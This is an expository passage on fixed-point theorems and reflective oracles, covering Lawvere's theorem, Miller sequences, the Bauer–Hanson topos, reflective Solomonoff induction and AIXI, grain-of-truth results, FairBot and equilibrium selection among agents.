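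Garrabrant first asked for something stronger, a homeomorphism, which is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. The inverse would assign a row to each function continuously, and Lawvere's proof would then give each continuous map g a fixed point that varies continuously with g. Fixed points can't always be chosen this way, because some families of maps force a jump. Let g_t(x) = x + t, cut off at 0 and 1 so that it stays in the interval. The only fixed point is 0 when t is negative and 1 when t is positive, so it jumps as t passes through 0, even though g_t changes continuously.

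David Simmons then excluded large classes of spaces. He proved that no metric space X has a uniformly continuous table whose rows include every uniformly continuous function from X into [0, 1]. His proof is a diagonal argument about how much functions change between nearby points. If X has arbitrarily close pairs of distinct points, Simmons chooses a sequence of pairs so close that no row changes by as much as 2⁻ᵏ across the k-th pair. He then builds a uniformly continuous function that changes by more than 2⁻ᵏ across the k-th pair for infinitely many k, so it cannot be a row. If distinct points of X cannot be arbitrarily close, every function on X is uniformly continuous and Cantor's theorem applies.

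Simmons extended the result to continuous functions on locally compact Polish spaces, which include the real line and all Euclidean spaces. (A Polish space has a countable dense subset and a topology that comes from a complete metric.) Each of these spaces has a metric that makes every continuous function uniformly continuous on bounded sets, so the same kind of argument works. A different argument, about the size of countable unions of compact sets, also excludes the rational numbers.

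In a preprint, McCallum shows that the answer is no for every space A where the question makes sense in Lawvere's setting. These are the spaces for which [0, 1]^A has an exponential topology, meaning one that makes continuous tables interchangeable with continuous maps from indices to rows. The proof relies on Lawvere's argument being constructive, so a description of the surjection would be enough to compute fixed points. McCallum then looks for a restricted model, closed under computation, that contains both such a description and a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point in the model.

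That last step looks wrong. The known maps of this kind act on a square, including one by V. P. Orevkov cited in *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2026). On the interval, every computable continuous map g has a computable fixed point. If g fixes a rational number, that number is computable. Otherwise, g(q) differs from q at every rational q, so a program can determine which is larger by computing g(q) accurately enough, and repeatedly halving the interval converges to a fixed point. The same reasoning applies in any model closed under computation.

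McCallum announced the result in a forum post, *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, where Alex Mennen corrected a side claim about computational complexity. The correction does not affect the doubtful step. Higuchi reported the result in October 2026 without reproducing the proof. Simmons's theorems are therefore much better supported than McCallum's general claim.

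McCallum also proposes a way around the obstacle by giving one set of agents two topologies. Each agent is a string of bits whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. In the finer topology, a continuous function may depend on countably many bits at once, while in the coarser one, finitely many bits must be enough to approximate its value to any accuracy. McCallum constructs a map from the agents with the finer topology onto the continuous functions on agents with the coarser one. Lawvere's proof then also requires the diagonal to be continuous in the coarser topology as well. McCallum says the construction can easily meet this condition, but Higuchi notes that a continuous surjection alone does not guarantee it.

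### A sequence that contains what it computes

A second complete table comes from computability theory. Miller's *Degrees of Unsolvability of Continuous Functions* (2004) proves that some continuous functions on [0, 1] have no simplest description, meaning one that a program can compute from any other description of the same function. The proof uses an unusual sequence of real numbers.

A program cannot read a whole real number at once, so it works from a name, a list of increasingly accurate rational approximations. Each sequence of reals has many names. From any one of them, a program can compute a real missing from the sequence. It starts with the interval [0, 1] and approximates the first term. If the approximation is at least 1/2, it keeps the left third of the interval, and otherwise the right third, so the part it keeps does not contain the first term. It repeats this with the second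 term and the remaining interval, and so on. The intervals shrink to a real that is not in the sequence.

However, the result depends on the name. If the first term is exactly 1/2, a name that approximates it as 0.51 leads to the left third, and a name that approximates it as 0.49 leads to the right third. Miller showed that this dependence is sometimes unavoidable. There is a sequence μ of reals in [0, 1] such that whenever program n computes the same real x from every name of μ, the n-th term of μ is x. Bauer and Hanson call μ a Miller sequence.

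Miller's proof uses a theorem of the same type as Kakutani's. For each sequence a and program n, let the n-th interval be the shortest closed interval containing every value compatible with what program n computes from the names of a. The set-valued map sends a to the set of sequences whose n-th term lies in the n-th interval for every n. A fixed point is a sequence μ whose terms lie in the intervals it determines. If program n computes the same x from every name of μ, its interval contains only x, so μ(n) = x. If the program never gives an answer, its interval is all of [0, 1] and μ(n) can be any number in it.

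A Miller sequence treats the liar just as a reflective oracle does. By Kleene's theorem, some program e computes 1 − μ(e) from every name of μ. Then μ(e) = 1 − μ(e), so μ(e) = 1/2.

### A topos with countable reals

Bauer and Hanson turn a Miller sequence into a topos, a category in which one can do much of ordinary mathematics. The law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice fail there. A real number in this topos comes with a program that computes it from every name of μ.

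It follows that the natural numbers map onto [0, 1]. If program m computes x from every name, then μ(m) = x, so m is an index for x. Each sequence of reals in [0, 1] likewise has a single program m that computes all its terms, and a computable function of m and n gives an index for the n-th term. The natural numbers therefore also map onto the Hilbert cube [0, 1]^ℕ, the space of all such sequences.

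This is Lawvere's hypothesis, with natural numbers as indices and [0, 1] as values. Within the topos, every map from [0, 1] to itself therefore has a fixed point. Several sequences, or even infinitely many, can be encoded as one, so the same holds for finite-dimensional cubes and the Hilbert cube. Bauer and Hanson derive Brouwer's theorem inside the topos quickly from Lawvere's, although they too needed a classical fixed point theorem to build the topos.

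The binary sequences remain uncountable, because swapping 0 and 1 still has no fixed point. This would make the reals uncountable too in ordinary mathematics, but not in the topos, because intuitionistic logic cannot prove that every real has a binary expansion, and a countable set may have uncountable subsets. Likewise, the points of the circle are countable in the topos, but sequences of those points are not, because a rotation has no fixed point.

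This topos also lacks the threshold map that would bring back the contradiction. Bauer and Hanson prove that no map on the reals has a jump, that is, a point where its value differs by more than some fixed amount from its values everywhere to the right. They leave open whether every map is continuous.

Bauer and Hanson do not cite the work on reflective oracles, but their construction is similar. In both, a set-valued fixed point theorem supplies a table indexed by programs, with some freedom where a program gives no answer. The table is complete for values in [0, 1] but not for definite bits. The main difference is that a Miller sequence involves no randomness. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in a tie, whereas a Miller sequence avoids it by counting only computations that give the same real for every name.

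Eisenstat hoped for a cartesian closed category whose maps are the O-computable ones, and expected something like the effective topos, a standard topos built from computable functions, to provide it. Every topos is cartesian closed, so Bauer and Hanson's topos has the structure he wanted. It also has a point-surjective map from ℕ to [0, 1]^ℕ. But its maps are computations from a Miller sequence, and showing that the O-computable functions form such a category remains a separate task.

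## Do agents escape the limits of self-reference, or only move them?

An agent with a reflective oracle can learn about a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself, which earlier theories of ideal prediction did not allow. But no ordinary computer can run such an agent exactly, the oracle answers some questions at random, and many oracles satisfy the definition.

### Predictors among their equals

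Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of bits. It treats every program as a hypothesis, gives shorter programs more weight, and shifts weight towards programs that have predicted the data well. The predictor needs more computing power than any of its hypotheses. Kusum explains that adding an ordinary deterministic oracle does not close this gap, because the hypotheses can use the oracle too.

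In their paper on Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues close the gap with a reflective oracle O. Each hypothesis is a machine with access to O that reads the bits so far and outputs the next one, modified so that it always halts. To predict the bit after a history x, the predictor draws a machine at random, favouring short ones, and calculates the probability that this machine would have produced x. It keeps the machine with that probability and otherwise draws again. Once it has kept a machine, it runs it on x and outputs the result. If two machines are equally likely to be drawn, and one gives x a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the predictor keeps the first four times as often, as Bayes' rule requires.

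This procedure is a machine with O, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. The predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones in any environment that a machine with O can generate. One such environment queries O about the predictor and outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. Whenever the predictor's probability for 1 differs from 1/2, the environment is certain to output the less likely bit, so the prediction is off by more than 1/2. Because the probabilities converge, this happens only finitely often, and the predictor eventually gives exactly 1/2 every time.

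Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting by choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) explained that the original AIXI cannot consider hypotheses about its own existence or about similarly powerful agents. The reflective version can consider both. If several reflective AIXIs learn that they share a world, they play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

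Kusum also found that if every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, the reflective predictor always learns this rule, even when the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn it if an adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits. Kusum's proof uses a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the reflective predictor's forecasts on odd ones. A machine with O can compute those forecasts, so the hybrid is in the predictor's hypothesis class, and the predictor gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hybrid gives it. Because the two agree on the odd bits, the product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits never falls below that fraction, so those probabilities must converge to 1.

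### The grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game can learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player chooses a best response to its beliefs and those beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This second condition is called a grain of truth. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

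Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to any belief about which strategy in the class the opponent is using. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting in a given round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class consists of strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Leike and colleagues note that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

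Their solution is the class of strategies that machines with O can compute. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a broad range of beliefs about the class. The proof assumes finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards and a computable rule for discounting future rewards.

A grain of truth does not guarantee that players converge to an equilibrium if they don't know what game they are in. Suppose two players repeat Matching Pennies without knowing the rules. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Each could have a prior under which departing from its routine probably leads to zero reward forever. Neither then finds it worthwhile to experiment, and play never approaches an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis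 at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. These agents explore enough to converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable environment, even an unknown one.

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They write that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their theorem shows that if the players know their own payoffs, observe every move and share one oracle, their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, if the players care mainly about the current round, both end up choosing heads about half the time. This happens even though a player with fixed beliefs always has some best response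 that involves no randomness, but machines with O may be unable to compute that response.

The same fact explains why an earlier impossibility theorem doesn't apply. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can satisfy a certain list of conditions. One condition is that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic companion in the class that only makes moves the random strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that their class violates this condition. Their counterexample is the strategy that, in round t, plays the opposite of O's answer about machine t. If machine t is deterministic, this strategy is certain to make a different move from it in round t, so machine t cannot be its companion.

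### FairBot

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) asks for an agent that treats every opponent as the opponent treats it. Let f_A(B) be the probability that agent A cooperates with agent B in a prisoner's dilemma. The desired agent, called FairBot (FB), must satisfy f_FB(A) = f_A(FB) for every agent A. In his version of the game, an agent's payoff is twice the probability that its opponent cooperates, minus the probability that the agent cooperates. An opponent that cooperates with FairBot with probability p therefore receives 2p − p = p, and does best by always cooperating.

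A complete table of policies does not guarantee that FairBot exists. For any agent A, it provides an agent A′ that treats each agent B as B treats A, but FairBot requires A′ and A to be the same agent. Garrabrant therefore needs a stronger property, called ubiquity. A table f is ubiquitous if, for every permitted map g from agents to policies, some agent x has f(x) = g(x). Let g send each agent B to the policy that cooperates with each agent A as often as A cooperates with B. Any agent x with f(x) = g(x) is then a FairBot.

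Eisenstat proved that the complete table for a reflective oracle O is ubiquitous, meaning that every O-computable map e from indices to rows agrees with the table at some index i. By Kleene's theorem, some program i behaves exactly like a program that computes the row e(i). Program i always halts, so the procedure that makes machines halt leaves its probabilities unchanged, and row i of the table is therefore e(i).

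The same property yields UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − p when its opponent cooperates with probability p. When FairBot plays UnfairBot, one tries to match the other's probability and the other tries to reverse it, as in Matching Pennies. This requires p = 1 − p, so both cooperate with probability 1/2.

### No reflective oracle is computable

One objection to this is that the agents rely on something no ordinary computer can provide. Suppose an ordinary program could compute O's answer probabilities to any accuracy. It could then estimate any entry of Eisenstat's table f, because the machine behind each entry makes one query per round and stops within k rounds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

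Suppose a reflective oracle O were computable. Then an ordinary program D could, on input n, estimate f(n)(n) with an error below 1/3, then output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D always halts and outputs a bit, so it is some row k of the table. If D outputs 1 on input k, then f(k)(k) = 1, so the estimate is above 2/3 and D outputs 0. If D outputs 0, then f(k)(k) = 0, so the estimate is below 1/3 and D outputs 1. Both cases are contradictions, so no reflective oracle is computable. Leike and colleagues point to a similar proof, based on a liar machine that computes O's answer about itself instead of querying O.

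A machine with O can follow the same steps without contradiction. Its entry at its own index is 1/2, as for the liar machine, so the first query of its binary search is a tie, which O answers at random. The estimate is therefore above 1/2 in some runs and below it in others. D cannot do this because it is an ordinary program and gets the same estimate on every run.

One reply is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle. The program of Leike and colleagues lists all queries in order. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the machines in those queries for at most k steps to check whether their outputs already show that the guess violates the definition. If the guess passes, the program refines it at stage k + 1. If no refinement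 passes, the program backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, and the existence of a reflective oracle guarantees an endless path of passing guesses, so the guess at each stage eventually stops changing. Agents built on such an oracle, including those that use Thompson sampling, are also limit-computable.

But no program can determine when the guesses have become accurate, because such a program would make O computable. An agent that stops after a finite time therefore has no guarantee that its current model of the other agents is accurate.

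Another reply is to limit the oracle to short computations. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, describes oracles that are accurate only about machines with a bounded running time. A simple time limit for each query fails, because a machine can query the oracle about a copy of itself with a much longer limit, and that copy can do the same. Such a chain could simulate any halting program. The post instead bounds the whole chain of queries. Only finitely many queries then matter for a given input size, so the oracle can be computable. It would still be powerful enough to determine whether a problem has a solution with one query about a machine that guesses a solution and checks it. A commenter noted that the existence proof is not yet rigorous but expected it to work.

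The diagonal argument no longer leads to a contradiction with these oracles. Computing an oracle's answers takes longer than the time limit, so the oracle need not be accurate about a program like D. But a program with more time can compute those answers and do the opposite of what the agents expect. Agents within the limit can predict one another's probabilities, but they cannot predict slower, more thorough programs.

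### What probabilities leave out

An agent with O can approximate another agent's probabilities as closely as it likes, but it can't foresee the outcome of a random choice. It also can't always determine whether a probability has reached a given threshold. This affects the agent's own behaviour too. Leike and colleagues note that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, but that machines with O typically cannot compute it. That would require a definite way to break exact ties.

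Kusum's theorem on calibration has a similar limit. A forecaster is calibrated if a fraction p of the bits to which it gives probability p turn out to be 1. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, as long as we group its forecasts into ranges with gradual edges. Suppose an adversary outputs 1 after every forecast of 1/2 or less, and 0 after every higher forecast. The theorem implies that the forecasts converge to 1/2. Yet if we split them sharply at 1/2, every forecast in the lower group is followed by a 1 and every forecast in the upper group by a 0. No machine with O can reliably act as this adversary, because it would have to decide exactly whether each forecast exceeds 1/2.

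A natural reply is that players need only the probabilities of each other's moves to play an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the equilibrium would fail if one player could foresee the other's actual move.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a harder problem in 2001. Rational players randomise in Matching Pennies only if both moves have exactly equal value to them. If a small random real number is added to each payoff, the values almost never match, so the players stop randomising, and at least one of them must either predict badly or pass up an easy win. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their theorem covers only countably many games, which excludes almost all such changes. They add that O determines how machines that never halt count in the players' beliefs, so it can make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection to the theorem, but the equality then depends on an oracle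 that fits the exact payoffs, and real agents have no obvious substitute for that.

### Who chooses the oracle?

Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If the drivers share the oracle O, its answers determine the side before either begins to reason. If one driver uses an oracle that favours left and the other uses one that favours right, each mispredicts the other and they crash.

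FairBot has the same problem when it plays against a copy of itself. Its rule requires only that both copies cooperate with the same probability, so every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent. As with the truth-teller, the choice of O determines the outcome, which here is whether the two copies cooperate.

Some research looks for cooperative oracles, which would select equilibria that are good for all the players. One obstacle is that Kakutani's theorem requires a convex set, and the outcomes available through the choice of oracle need not form one. For example, suppose player A tosses a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle O whether A plays heads with probability above 1/2. The probability is exactly 1/2, so O may answer 1 with any probability x. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query, then makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is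 0.

| x | move 1 | move 2 | move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| average of the two rows | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| about 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

No value of x gives the average in the third row. Move 1 has probability 62.5% only if x is about 0.79, and then the other two probabilities are wrong. The known way to turn a cooperative equilibrium into an oracle avoids this problem by requiring each player's strategy to change continuously. But this requirement excludes best responses in Matching Pennies, because they jump at 1/2.

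Wyeth and colleagues describe the shared oracle as a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They find the assumption more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself. More speculatively, they suggest it might also apply to members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

Meulemans and colleagues apply the idea to agents that are part of the world they reason about, a situation Abram Demski and Garrabrant call embedded agency. The agents they model predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent facing an identical copy in the prisoner's dilemma can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's, and so cooperate, whereas in the Nash equilibrium both defect. These agents converge to a different kind of equilibrium, in which each acts as well as it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

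Meulemans and colleagues also construct a more specialised oracle, which answers queries only about the forecasts of one universal predictor. It ignores the probability that machines never halt, whereas a reflective oracle assigns that probability arbitrarily. But machines can call the specialised oracle only a limited number of times, and the agents must plan approximately. It is also tied to one prior, whereas a reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. The specialised oracle doesn't settle the selection problem either. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether a given prior determines a unique predictor of this kind, and their convergence theorems still assume that all the agents use the same oracle.

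### Where the two sides differ

Part of the disagreement is mostly about what "predict" means. Agents that share a reflective oracle can know the probabilities of each other's moves, but the diagonal argument still rules out knowing the moves themselves in general. The Future of Humanity Institute made both points, which are compatible, in the same announcement. It said that reflective oracles let agents reason consistently about one another, and that real agents with similar resources "cannot perfectly predict each other in full generality".

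The more substantial question is whether an uncomputable ideal tells us anything about bounded agents. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged in a 2015 talk that "the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles". They said real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when predicting other predictors, and presented their theory as a step towards understanding such systems. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their idealised agents could set a gold standard for learning among many agents. Wyeth and colleagues more cautiously treat a reflective oracle as one possible model of how people's reasoning about one another's reasoning stops, as it must because people have limited computing power. They think limit-computability makes this "at least distantly plausible".

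Limit-computability supports that view only weakly, because it doesn't bound how long the approximation takes. A theorem showing that agents with resource-limited oracles learn to predict one another would be much stronger evidence. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes a reflective version of AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on time and program length, but does not construct it.
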